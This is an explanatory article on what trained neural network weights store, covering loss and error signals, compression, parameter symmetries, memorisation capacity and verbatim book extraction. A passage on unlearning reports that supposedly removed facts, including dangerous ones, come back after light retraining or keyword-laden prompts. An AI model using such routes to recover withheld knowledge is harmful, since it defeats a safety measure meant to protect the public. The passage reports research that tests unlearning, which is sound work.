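# What information trained neural network weights store and how it relates to prediction error

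## Weights, predictions and prediction error

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that arithmetic, and each one sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the ones the designers want. The weights then stay fixed while people use the network. A small image classifier may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model may have many billions. *What are Weights?*, a Stanford HAI glossary entry, calls the learned weights the model's "knowledge" and says that they encode patterns from the training data. This usual introductory description doesn't explain what the patterns are, or whether "encode" means more than that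 different data would have produced different weights.

Some networks are small enough to describe in full. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) includes one that computes "exclusive or": the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input connects with a weight of +1 to both the output unit and a hidden unit (one that sits between input and output). The hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit switches on when it receives more than 1.5, and the output unit when it receives more than 0.5. When both inputs are 1, the hidden unit receives 2 and switches on, so the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off. When only one input is 1, the hidden unit receives 1 and stays off, so the output unit receives 1 and switches on. The units' on and off values, called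 activations, change with the inputs, while the five weights and two thresholds, all of which training can adjust, are the same in every run.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, point out that a model can learn a lot from predicting the next token. For example, a model that gives a high probability to "Woolf" at the end of a sentence naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* must have something in its weights that favours that name. They also note that a prompt changes the context and the activations but not the weights. Typing a fact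 into a prompt therefore does not store it in the weights, even if the model uses it well.

The surprisal of a token measures how badly the model predicted it. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave the token, measured in bits. A token predicted with certainty has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. For example, if the model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1 bit and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits per token.

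That average is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. (Software usually takes natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions, but Jurafsky and Martin show that the formula simplifies when one of them comes from a real text. The token that came next is assigned probability 1 and all others 0, so every term drops out except the one for the correct token. The probabilities the model gave the wrong tokens affect the loss only by leaving less for the correct one.

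Perplexity is two raised to the average surprisal, here 2² = 4. The probability of the whole text gives the same result. The model assigned the text a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and a model that gave four tokens equal probability at each of the two steps would also have assigned it 1/16. Because perplexity is an average per token, it depends on how a model splits text into tokens, and Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that split it the same way.

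### One step of training

The training program takes a batch of text, has the model predict every token from the true tokens before it, and computes the average loss. For each weight separately, it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower that loss, and how steeply. It moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, moving those with a steeper effect further, and goes on to the next batch. This procedure is called gradient descent, and Rumelhart and colleagues pictured it as walking downhill on a surface whose height, at each setting of the weights, is the error.

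For a language model, this first round of training is called pretraining. Developers usually follow it with instruction tuning, which applies the same loss to examples of instructions and good responses, and then with reward-based training on people's preferences between responses.

### The loss and the error signal

People use "prediction error" for two things, which causes a good deal of confusion about weights. One is the loss, a single number for a whole batch of predictions. The other is the error signal, a vector that the training program sends backwards through the network. It gives the direction and amount by which each unit's output should change to lower the loss.

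Rumelhart and colleagues defined a network's overall error as a sum of squared differences between its outputs and the targets. They defined the error signal at an output unit as the difference between its target and its output, multiplied by how much the output changes with a small change in the unit's input. Hidden units have no targets, so the algorithm computes their error signals from those of the units they feed into, working backward layer by layer from the output. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the receiving unit multiplied by the activation of the sending unit.

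Two predictions can have the same loss but very different error signals. At the output layer of a language model, the error signal is, up to a constant factor, the target distribution minus the predicted one. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2 in two predictions, so the loss is 1 bit each time. If it put the remaining half on a single wrong token, the error signal pushes that token down by 1/2. If it spread that half evenly over a hundred wrong tokens, the signal pushes each of them down by 1/200.

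The two also part ways at the end of training. Imagine a context that is followed by "heads" half the time and by "tails" the other half, with nothing to show which is coming. The best possible prediction is 1/2 for each, and it costs 1 bit every time, forever. The error signals do not vanish on any single example either, but those from "heads" and those from "tails" point in opposite directions and cancel on average. The weights stop drifting while the loss stays at 1 bit. (Some surprise goes away with more training and some, like this, never does.)

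### Why neither is written in the weights

A trained network computes its predictions from its weights and an input, and whether a prediction is an error depends on the target it is compared with. The weights therefore don't contain predictions or errors in the way that a file contains text. For example, the seven numbers of the exclusive-or network produce no output until someone supplies two inputs. The network's outputs match the exclusive-or table on all four possible inputs, but one of the four is wrong if the target is plain "or", where 1 and 1 should give 1.

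A language model's weights determine what it predicts from any context it is given. Its loss also depends on the text being predicted, so the same model can have a low perplexity on English news and a very high one on text in a language its training data lacked. The error signal exists only during a training step, when the training program uses it to change the weights and then discards it.

A result in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) seems to contradict this. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 30,000 small image classifiers on each of four datasets, with 4,970 weights per network and widely varying training settings. They then trained other programs to estimate each classifier's test accuracy from its weights alone. On one dataset, a version of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, the best program explained more than 98% of the variation in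 accuracy, using 56 summary statistics of the layers, such as means and variances. The task has since become a standard benchmark, and *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) compares many methods on it.

So accuracy can be predicted from weights. Unterthiner and colleagues state that this is possible because they hold the source of the images fixed, which means each setting of the weights has exactly one accuracy. They trained their predictor on thousands of other networks whose accuracy on that source was already known. It could also rank networks trained on datasets it had not been trained on, which suggests that some marks of successful training are fairly general. Part of this ranking may be easy, since many networks in the collection never did better than guessing, and telling a failed run from a working one takes less precision than measuring error. The classifier itself does not use these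 marks when it labels an image.

### Three senses of "store"

The last point depends on what "store" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in how neuroscience, philosophy and computer science use the word "representation". Some researchers require only that an internal state carry information about something, some that the information be useful or in a usable format, and some that the system actually use it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry information about the identity of the object in view, but they need much more processing before anything could act on that information. The paper discusses momentary states, which in a network are the activations, but with some care the same distinctions can be applied to weights.

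Weights carry information about something if they would have been predictably different had that thing been different. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) measures this information as I(w; D), the mutual information between the weights w and the dataset D. It is highest when the weights memorise the dataset and zero when they are constant or pure noise. Mutual information is defined over the range of weights that training might have produced from a range of possible datasets, so a single set of trained weights, taken by itself, has no mutual information with anything.

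Information in the weights is **readable** if some procedure can recover it, so what counts as readable depends on the procedure. Asking the model a question is a weak procedure, and retraining it is a much stronger one. A popular choice is the linear probe, a simple formula fitted to pick out some quantity from the activations. A linear probe can miss information that is present in the weights, while a very powerful procedure may supply the information itself instead of recovering it from the weights.

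Information is **used** when the network relies on it, so that removing it changes what the network does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing this by removing or altering the information and checking whether later computations change as expected. Use also depends on the task, since a network may rely on a fact to answer one kind of question but not another.

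Attempts to make language models forget show that weights can contain information in one of these senses but not in another. "Unlearning" methods alter a model's weights so that the model stops giving certain answers, for example about dangerous subjects. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, asked whether these methods remove the information or only make it harder to access. Their standard for removal is the statistical one. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has removed this fact, the resulting weights should differ only by chance from those of a model trained in a world where the organization was founded in 1949.

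Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning, which is training meant to remove information from a model, leaves that information in the weights. They collected facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them, mostly in Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two of the three methods sharply cut the model's accuracy on these facts, and the third cut it less. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Because the 628 give no clue to the 157, any answers the model recovered must already have been in the weights. Accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Facts that Deeb and Roger had added themselves with a short extra round of training were harder to recover, so the 88% figure applies to facts learned in pretraining.

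The altered models still stored the dates, which retraining could recover but a direct question could not. Retraining may not even be necessary. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasising the relevant keywords in the prompt, without changing the weights, recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that information has left the weights.

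A probe can also recover information that a network doesn't use in its predictions. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a network trained to predict the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovered the system's energy from the network's activations almost without error. Yet when the researchers replaced the energy value in the activations with another realistic one, the next prediction changed no more than it did after a random change of the same size. When the network was trained for a different objective, the same component did affect its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse in image models that count objects, where some activations strongly influenced the answer although probes recovered little of the count from them. These findings concern activations and apply only partly to weights. The input the network had just received determined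 the system's energy, so finding that energy in the activations reveals rather little about what training stored in the weights.

### Four accounts of what weights hold

Four descriptions of trained weights are in circulation.

- The weights are a predictor: they specify a function from contexts to probabilities.
- The weights are stored training data, a compressed and partial copy of the texts the model learned from.
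- The weights are an accumulation of past errors, the starting values plus every correction that the error signals ever produced.
- The weights are learned structure, such as algorithms and models of the world that work on new inputs too.

All four descriptions can be true of the same network. The exclusive-or network predicts an output for each pair of inputs, and its predictions reproduce a table of four rows. If gradient descent had produced its seven numbers, they would be the sum of some starting values and many corrections. The network also has a part with a recognisable job, the hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on.

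*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies to AI a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. "Predictor" describes the problem, and "learned structure" mostly describes the procedure. The other two accounts fit the scheme less well because they explain where the weights came from, one by tracing them to the data and the other by tracing them to the steps of training.

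Compatible descriptions of what weights store can still differ about amounts, but the exclusive-or network is too small to show this. Its table has only four rows, so a network that had memorised them would give the same answers as one that had learned the rule. A language model is constantly given contexts that were not in its training data, and in those contexts memorising and learning the rule would produce different behaviour.

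## The view that weights encode a predictor

The argument for calling a language model's weights a predictor starts from how training works:

- Training changes the weights only in response to the loss.
- The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in its training text.
- So what training puts into the weights is a rule for turning contexts into probabilities.

On this view, a model that has learned that Paris is in France has learned to give high probabilities to certain tokens after certain contexts. If the fact had not affected any prediction, it would not have affected the loss, and gradient descent would not have changed the weights to encode it.

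A model that predicts single tokens well enough must also model longer passages well. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a limit on how well any test can distinguish a model's text from real text using the next k tokens and everything before them. For texts of n tokens, the test's advantage is at most √(k × KL / 2n), where KL is the KL divergence, the extra surprisal of real text under the model compared with its true source, in natural-logarithm units. For example, if the extra surprisal is one unit over 1,000 tokens, a test that uses the next ten tokens has an advantage of at most √(10/2000), or about 7 percentage points. Nobody can calculate this bound for a real language model, because the surprisal of ordinary text under its true source is unknown. But the bound shows that if a model's excess loss is very low, its ten-token passages can't be easy to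 distinguish from real ones.

### From predictor to compressor

Any model that predicts the next token can also compress text, using a method called arithmetic coding. In the two-token text from the previous section, the model gave the tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The encoder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. The actual first token gets half the range, for example from 0 to 1/2. The encoder keeps that half and divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way. The actual second token gets an eighth of it, for example from 1/4 to 5/16.

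The encoder now only has to identify this final range. In binary, every number from 1/4 up to 5/16 begins 0.0100, so the four digits 0100 are enough. A decoder with the same model makes the same divisions, checks which share the number falls into at each step, and recovers the text exactly.

Four bits is also the total surprisal of the text, 1 + 3. With exact arithmetic, the code for a text of any length is less than two bits longer than its total surprisal. How well the method compresses therefore depends almost entirely on how good the predictions are, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. A compressor can also be turned into a predictor. For example, gzip implies a probability for every continuation of a file, and that probability halves with each bit the continuation adds to the compressed size.

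In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress data by arithmetic coding. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech, in pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the model, which would outweigh the savings.

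| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on images and 16.4% on speech. By either set of figures, a model trained on text beat compressors made for images and audio.

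Chinchilla was probably not trained on this kind of data, and its weights did not change during the test. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model uses regularities in the earlier part of each piece to predict the rest. Compression did improve as the pieces went on. By contrast, the small transformer, with 3.2 million weights, more than doubled the size of the images and speech. So the predictor encoded in a large model's weights can include ways of adapting to unfamiliar data.

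### The blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay by the writer Ted Chiang (2023), treats the model itself as a lossy compressed file, whereas arithmetic coding uses the weights to compress other text without loss. The essay begins with a photocopier that stored one copy of similar-looking parts of a page and reused it. When a German company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy labelled all three as 14.13. Chiang compared a language model's made-up facts to these errors, since both come from filling in lost detail with something plausible.

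The predictor view explains why a model can give the gist of a page that it can't quote, and why its mistakes read as smoothly as its correct answers. But models can also reproduce some long texts almost entirely. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, report that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book word for word from a short piece of its opening. They consider a passage memorised when the model gives its tokens unusually high probabilities. The predictor view can therefore describe memorised text as well as grammar, so calling the weights a predictor doesn't specify how much of either they contain.

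Chiang also argued that the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also do sums that aren't in the file. He thought GPT-3 had not learned these rules, because it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right and seemed not to carry the 1. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Chiang also proposed that the analogy with lossy compression would no longer apply if models began producing text good enough to train new models on. Developers now do train models on synthetic data, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, call such data crucial for further progress once natural data run out. By Chiang's test, the analogy looks weaker than it did in 2023.

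### Many weights, one predictor

Even if training puts a predictor into the weights, the weights may also store other information. One reason to think so is that many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of ten neurons can therefore be arranged in 3,628,800 orders that all give the same output. Many networks also use ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it also leaves the output unchanged. For a layer of d neurons, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! orders and d free scaling factors. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) reports that in some networks these are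 the only changes that preserve the function, while others may have further "hidden" symmetries.

Rescaling leaves a network's predictions unchanged, but it affects how they change if training continues. For example, a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight, one outgoing weight and an input of 1 gives an output of 4 whether its weights are 2 and 2 or 4 and 1. If the target is higher and one training step increases each weight by a tenth of the other, the first pair becomes 2.2 and 2.2, with an output of 4.84, and the second becomes 4.1 and 1.4, with an output of 5.74. The outputs now differ even though both pairs started with the same prediction, loss and error signal at the output, so how the weights change depends on their current values as well as on the loss.

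Networks that compute the same function can differ by more than swapped or rescaled neurons. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with more neurons than their function needs. Because the spare neurons can duplicate one another or cancel out, two such networks can compute exactly the same function while the patterns of similarity among their activations are almost unrelated. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights that compute a function makes this pattern unique. This helps the predictor view because developers often penalise large weights during training, but training isn't guaranteed to find the smallest ones.

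A language model computes a token's probability by comparing a vector for the context with a vector for the token. If two models give exactly the same probabilities everywhere, then under a mild condition their context vectors are the same up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. But trained models' probabilities match only approximately, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the guarantee fails in that case. They construct pairs of models that both give almost all the probability to the same answer, which makes their predictions as close as one likes, yet no linear transformation relates their context vectors. They also found similar mismatches between image classifiers that performed about equally well. We can therefore infer less about a model's internals from a low loss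 than the exact theorem suggests.

### Writing a memory without changing performance

In *Cyclic perturbations encode memories in trained neural networks without loss of performance*, Kerr Winter and Janssen (2026) deliberately stored something else in the weights of trained networks, using a method borrowed from physics. If an experimenter repeatedly shears a suspension of particles back and forth by a fixed amount, the particles settle into positions where that amount of shearing no longer makes them collide. The experimenter can later recover the amount by finding how much shearing makes them collide again.

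Kerr Winter and Janssen trained 50 networks, each with 410 weights, to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 5,000 images that were each reduced to ten numbers. They kept the 41 networks whose training loss fell below 10⁻⁸. To write a memory, they added 0.000025 to every weight, ran gradient descent for 2,000 steps, and repeated this until the added shifts totaled 0.001. They then subtracted the shifts in the same way to complete one cycle.

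If the loss stays at zero throughout a cycle, gradient descent makes no corrections and the weights return to their starting values. Any rise in the loss causes gradient descent to shift the weights, so they end the cycle at different values. After many cycles, the network settles at weights where a sweep of 0.001 no longer disturbs it.

The researchers read the memory by running one cycle on copies of the network, each with a different sweep size, and counting the weights that did not return to within 0.000005 of their starting values. After enough writing cycles, the count rose sharply once the sweep passed 0.001, which revealed the stored number. They also wrote two numbers at once, 0.001 and 0.0005. The smaller one faded after about 140 repetitions, but when they added a weak, randomly changing slope to the loss during writing, they could still read both after 360. Writing a single number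 for 200 cycles did not discernibly change the networks' losses on 1,000 unseen images.

The experiment shows that weights can hold readable information that has no measurable effect on how well the network predicts. The researchers shifted the weights themselves, though, so it doesn't show that ordinary training leaves such information behind. The networks were also tiny, and their loss is exactly zero once they classify every training image by a wide enough margin. A language model's cross-entropy loss has no such flat region at its minimum, so it isn't clear that the method would work there.

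### Connections that make predictions worse

Ordinary training leaves some unhelpful content in the weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe work at Anthropic on a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. They wanted to know how strongly each part of the model directly affects every other part, for example how much the token "IN" raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. They call these direct effects "virtual weights". The model has about 331 million of them, which are products of its stored weights and are not stored separately.

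All of these effects pass through a channel only 256 numbers wide, so they can't all be set independently. For example, in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct effect of "IN" is to raise the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it influences the output, but it usually has very little influence because other parts of the model outweigh it.

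Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much the model's probabilities would change without it, and its helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), on a total of 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the remaining roughly 40% did only slight harm, and many were too close to zero to classify with confidence. The total benefit from the helpful weights was about thirteen times the total harm from the others.

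The most effective virtual weights were almost all helpful, as one would expect if training mainly improves predictions. But training adjusts the stored weights, each of which affects many virtual weights, so a change that helps through one virtual weight can do some harm through another. Gradient descent can still make such a change if it lowers the overall loss.

### Is the surplus idle?

A defender of the predictor view can reply that anything in the weights that doesn't affect predictions shouldn't count as part of what the network has learned. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) supports a mathematical version of this reply. It treats weight settings that differ only by swaps and rescalings as a single point, since they all give the same function.

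This reply seems right for the order of the neurons, but it works less well for the number that Kerr Winter and Janssen wrote into their networks. The weights contain that number, and a known procedure can read it, although the network doesn't use it to classify digits. Leaving it out means counting only the information the network uses, and someone asking what could be recovered from a set of weights would have good reason to count unused information too.

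The surplus can also affect predictions once the weights change. The two ReLU neurons above gave the same output only until the next training step, and the procedure for reading the written number is a short period of further training. Developers usually train language models further after pretraining, and two models that make the same predictions now may respond differently to the same additional data.

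The connection from "IN" to "utions" slightly changes the model's probabilities, so it is part of the predictor that the weights compute, even though it makes that predictor worse. A defender of this view can accept this, but then "predictor" has to mean whatever function the weights compute, including its mistakes.

A more serious gap in the argument is that the weights determine predictions for every possible context, but the loss measures only those on the training text. When Theiss and colleagues trained small networks on the exclusive-or task from random starting weights, the solutions fell into two families that gave the right answers for the four input pairs but computed different functions elsewhere. The loss on those four pairs can't explain the difference, which must come from the starting weights and the way training proceeded. The same applies to a language model's predictions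 in unfamiliar contexts, where people often most want to know what it has learned.

### What a predictor has to learn

Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictive model with limited computing power can benefit from learning more than the probabilities of the process that produced its data. With unlimited computing power, matching those probabilities would be enough, because the process is the best possible predictor of its own output.

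One of their examples is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at each step according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule is short, but using it to find the state many steps ahead means applying it over and over. The researchers trained one transformer to predict the later state directly and another to work through the states in between. With enough computation, the step-by-step model suddenly improved, probably because it had learned the rule. With less computation, the direct model did better. It couldn't apply the rule that many times, so it had to learn how larger patterns move across the row and what happens when they collide, which aren't stated in the rule. An estimate of how much structure the direct model had absorbed was larger than the short rule would require, so the researchers infer that it learned these patterns.

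The order of the data can also affect what a model with limited computing power learns. Finzi and colleagues trained one model on chess games written with the moves before the final board position, and another on games written with the position first. In principle a complete record is equally predictable in both orders, so an ideal predictor would gain nothing from the change. But by the researchers' estimate, the board-first model absorbed more structure, probably because it had to work out the moves from the final position. After further training on two new tasks, the models were equally good at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the board-first model was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

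## The view that weights store training data

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues assigned a random class to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Several standard image-classification networks still learned to give every training photograph its assigned label, using the same training settings as with the correct labels, but they did no better than guessing on new images.

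The result gives a lower bound on the information stored in those weights. Recording a random choice among ten classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 choices take about 166,000 bits. The photographs give no clue to the labels, so a network that gets them all right must store those bits in its weights. One of the networks had about 1.6 million weights, so the lower bound is about a tenth of a bit per weight.

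Ordinary training can therefore make a network memorise a whole dataset's labels, but it doesn't necessarily do so when the images contain patterns that predict the labels. Networks trained on the true labels also fitted the training images perfectly, and they classified most new photographs correctly, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show how much a network has memorised.

### Counting memorised bits

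Everything a network learns from random labels is memorisation. With real text, memorisation is harder to identify, because a model that produces a sentence may have seen it in training or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with the correct 31-digit number. The question and answer may well be in the training data, but a model that can multiply does not need to store them. They therefore reject the common practice of calling a text memorised whenever someone can get the model to produce it.

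Their own measure needs a second model, called the reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the data source. Memorisation is the number of bits that the trained model saves over the reference model in compressing a text:

mem(x) = log₂ max{p_trained(x), p_reference(x)} − log₂ p_reference(x)

For example, if a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the passage takes 220 bits with the trained model, the memorised amount is zero, because someone with both models would use the reference. Unlike the mutual information I(w; D), this measure works for a single model and a single text.

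To find out how much a model can hold, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on datasets of random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. The reference model is exact here because the best possible prediction for an unseen random string gives every token the same probability. They used datasets of many sizes and trained each model for a million steps.

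The models memorised small datasets completely. As the number of strings in the dataset increased, the total number of memorised bits rose to a ceiling and stayed there. This ceiling, the model's capacity, grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight, though individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. A model with 6.86 million weights held about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. These capacities are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss settings of the weights that would store more.

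Most of these runs used 16 bits of memory per weight. Doubling that to 32 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models used almost none of the added precision for storage.

### When real text exceeds capacity

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with web text, after removing duplicates. With very little data, the models again stored the examples and could complete any training passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. As the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, predictions on unseen text got worse. Once the dataset contained more bits than the model could hold, those predictions improved quickly and memorisation fell, as measured against a large reference model. The researchers suggest that a model without room for separate examples has to share weights between them, and so learns what the examples have in common.

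Models trained on the largest datasets could still complete some training passages exactly, but they completed unseen passages just as often, so memorisation isn't needed to explain the successes. The first version of the paper described the change at capacity as "grokking", meaning generalisation that arrives suddenly and late. The version selected for an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, drops that word from its abstract but keeps the estimate of 3.6 bits.

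The fall in memorisation comes partly from how it was measured. A passage counts as zero whenever the large reference model predicts it better than the small model does, and a small model trained on a lot of text will predict most passages worse. The small model could still store some information about a particular passage. The reference model was also trained on a bigger collection that included the same text, so anything both models memorised counts as general knowledge. If both could recite a famous speech, for example, the speech would score close to zero. Neither problem affects the figure for random strings.

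Morris and colleagues detected weaker traces of training data with a second test, membership inference, which uses how low a model's loss on a text is to judge whether the text was in its training data. The test scored as high as 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, in a case where they could extract no passages at all. The weights held enough information to show that those passages had been in the training data, but too little to reproduce them. Membership also becomes harder to detect as the training set grows. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million samples and 0.55 after 171 million. Morris and colleagues predict that for current language models, which train on at least 100 tokens per weight, the method can't beat guessing on an average text.

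### Facts take more room than strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models can store. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one six random attributes, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They wrote these up as short biographies, with new sentence patterns and a new order each time. Because they generated the facts at random, they knew how many bits it takes to record them all. They used how well a trained model predicted the facts to calculate the minimum number of bits its weights stored.

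The models held about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. Storing the trained weights with 8 bits each did not change the 2-bit figure, but storing them with 4 bits each lowered it to 0.7 bits.

Part of the gap between 2 bits and 3.6 bits arises because the 2-bit figure measures facts in a usable form, while the 3.6-bit figure measures raw text. Each random string was fixed, and the model only had to continue it. The biographies were worded in many different ways, so the model had to connect a person to a birth date however the sentence was phrased, and after some further training it could also answer questions about the facts. It had to learn the sentence patterns too, which Allen-Zhu and Li didn't count.

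The number of repetitions also differed. A dataset of 36,000 random strings would have just filled the 6.86-million-weight model, and each string would have appeared more than 50,000 times over a million training steps. This may matter less than it seems, because Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that more than 1,000 repetitions would add little. The 2-bit figure comes from the calculation above. Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an estimate made by quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits, but quantisation was a separate test.

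### How much of the training text can fit

The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per weight. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues estimate that text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity. The real ratio is probably higher, since 7 terabytes is less than half a byte per token and an English token is usually about four characters long.

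A verbatim copy needs far more than 0.002 bits per token. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, which at four bytes per token is roughly 2.7 bits per token. At that rate, 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 11 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the training text. Those tokens would fill the whole 3.6 gigabytes, leaving no room for whatever lets a model predict Wikipedia that well.

Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 bits per weight as a general fact about language models, because the figure comes from small models trained under conditions quite unlike commercial ones. The warning is fair, but the exact figure hardly affects the conclusion that most of the training text can't be in the weights word for word. Even if all 16 bits of every weight held training text, the average would stay below 0.01 bits per token.

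The facts in a text take up much less space than its wording. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits of facts, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. This is a best case because it assumes clean data and plenty of repetition. It still means a model could store most of the facts in an encyclopedia but hardly any of its sentences.

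### Whole books from one prompt

Weights nevertheless store some long texts. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, and Lemley and Cooper, who both worked on the paper, describe the results. The researchers extracted the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B using beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and always gives the same text for the same prompt. The output scored 99.2% on a simple measure of similarity to the 304-page book. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British and American spelling. Given only the first sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the same model produced hundreds of pages of the book almost word for word.

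Throughout both books, when given 50 tokens, the model assigned a probability of over 95% to the exact 50 tokens that came next. For books that the model can't have seen, such as sequels published after its training, that probability was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. So even if the model reproduces a passage only once in 1,000 attempts, that is strong evidence of memorisation.

Some legal scholars doubt that extraction reveals what the weights contain. Haviv and colleagues (2026) compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program turns faint signals into an image and may supply much of the content itself. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no such program, because the model itself generates the text. The amounts of information support this answer. A one-sentence prompt carries a few hundred bits at most, while a 300-page novel has roughly 100,000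 tokens, or 270,000 bits at the rate for Wikipedia. Beam search contains no text of its own, so nearly all of those bits must come from the weights.

The same method failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. Given the opening sentences, the model wrote a different story in a similar voice. That story included the hero's name, James Stark, and his nickname, Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. The weights evidently held some information about the book without holding its text. A failed extraction is weaker evidence than a successful one, because later methods keep finding passages that earlier ones missed. Lemley and Cooper cite work from 2026 in which further training a model on some books made it possible to extract others from its earlier training data.

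### Averages and repetition

These extractions don't conflict with the calculation for Llama 3. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights can store about 250 billion bits, and a novel of 270,000 bits takes up roughly a millionth of that. The calculation rules out storing most books, but a model could store any particular one using very little of its capacity.

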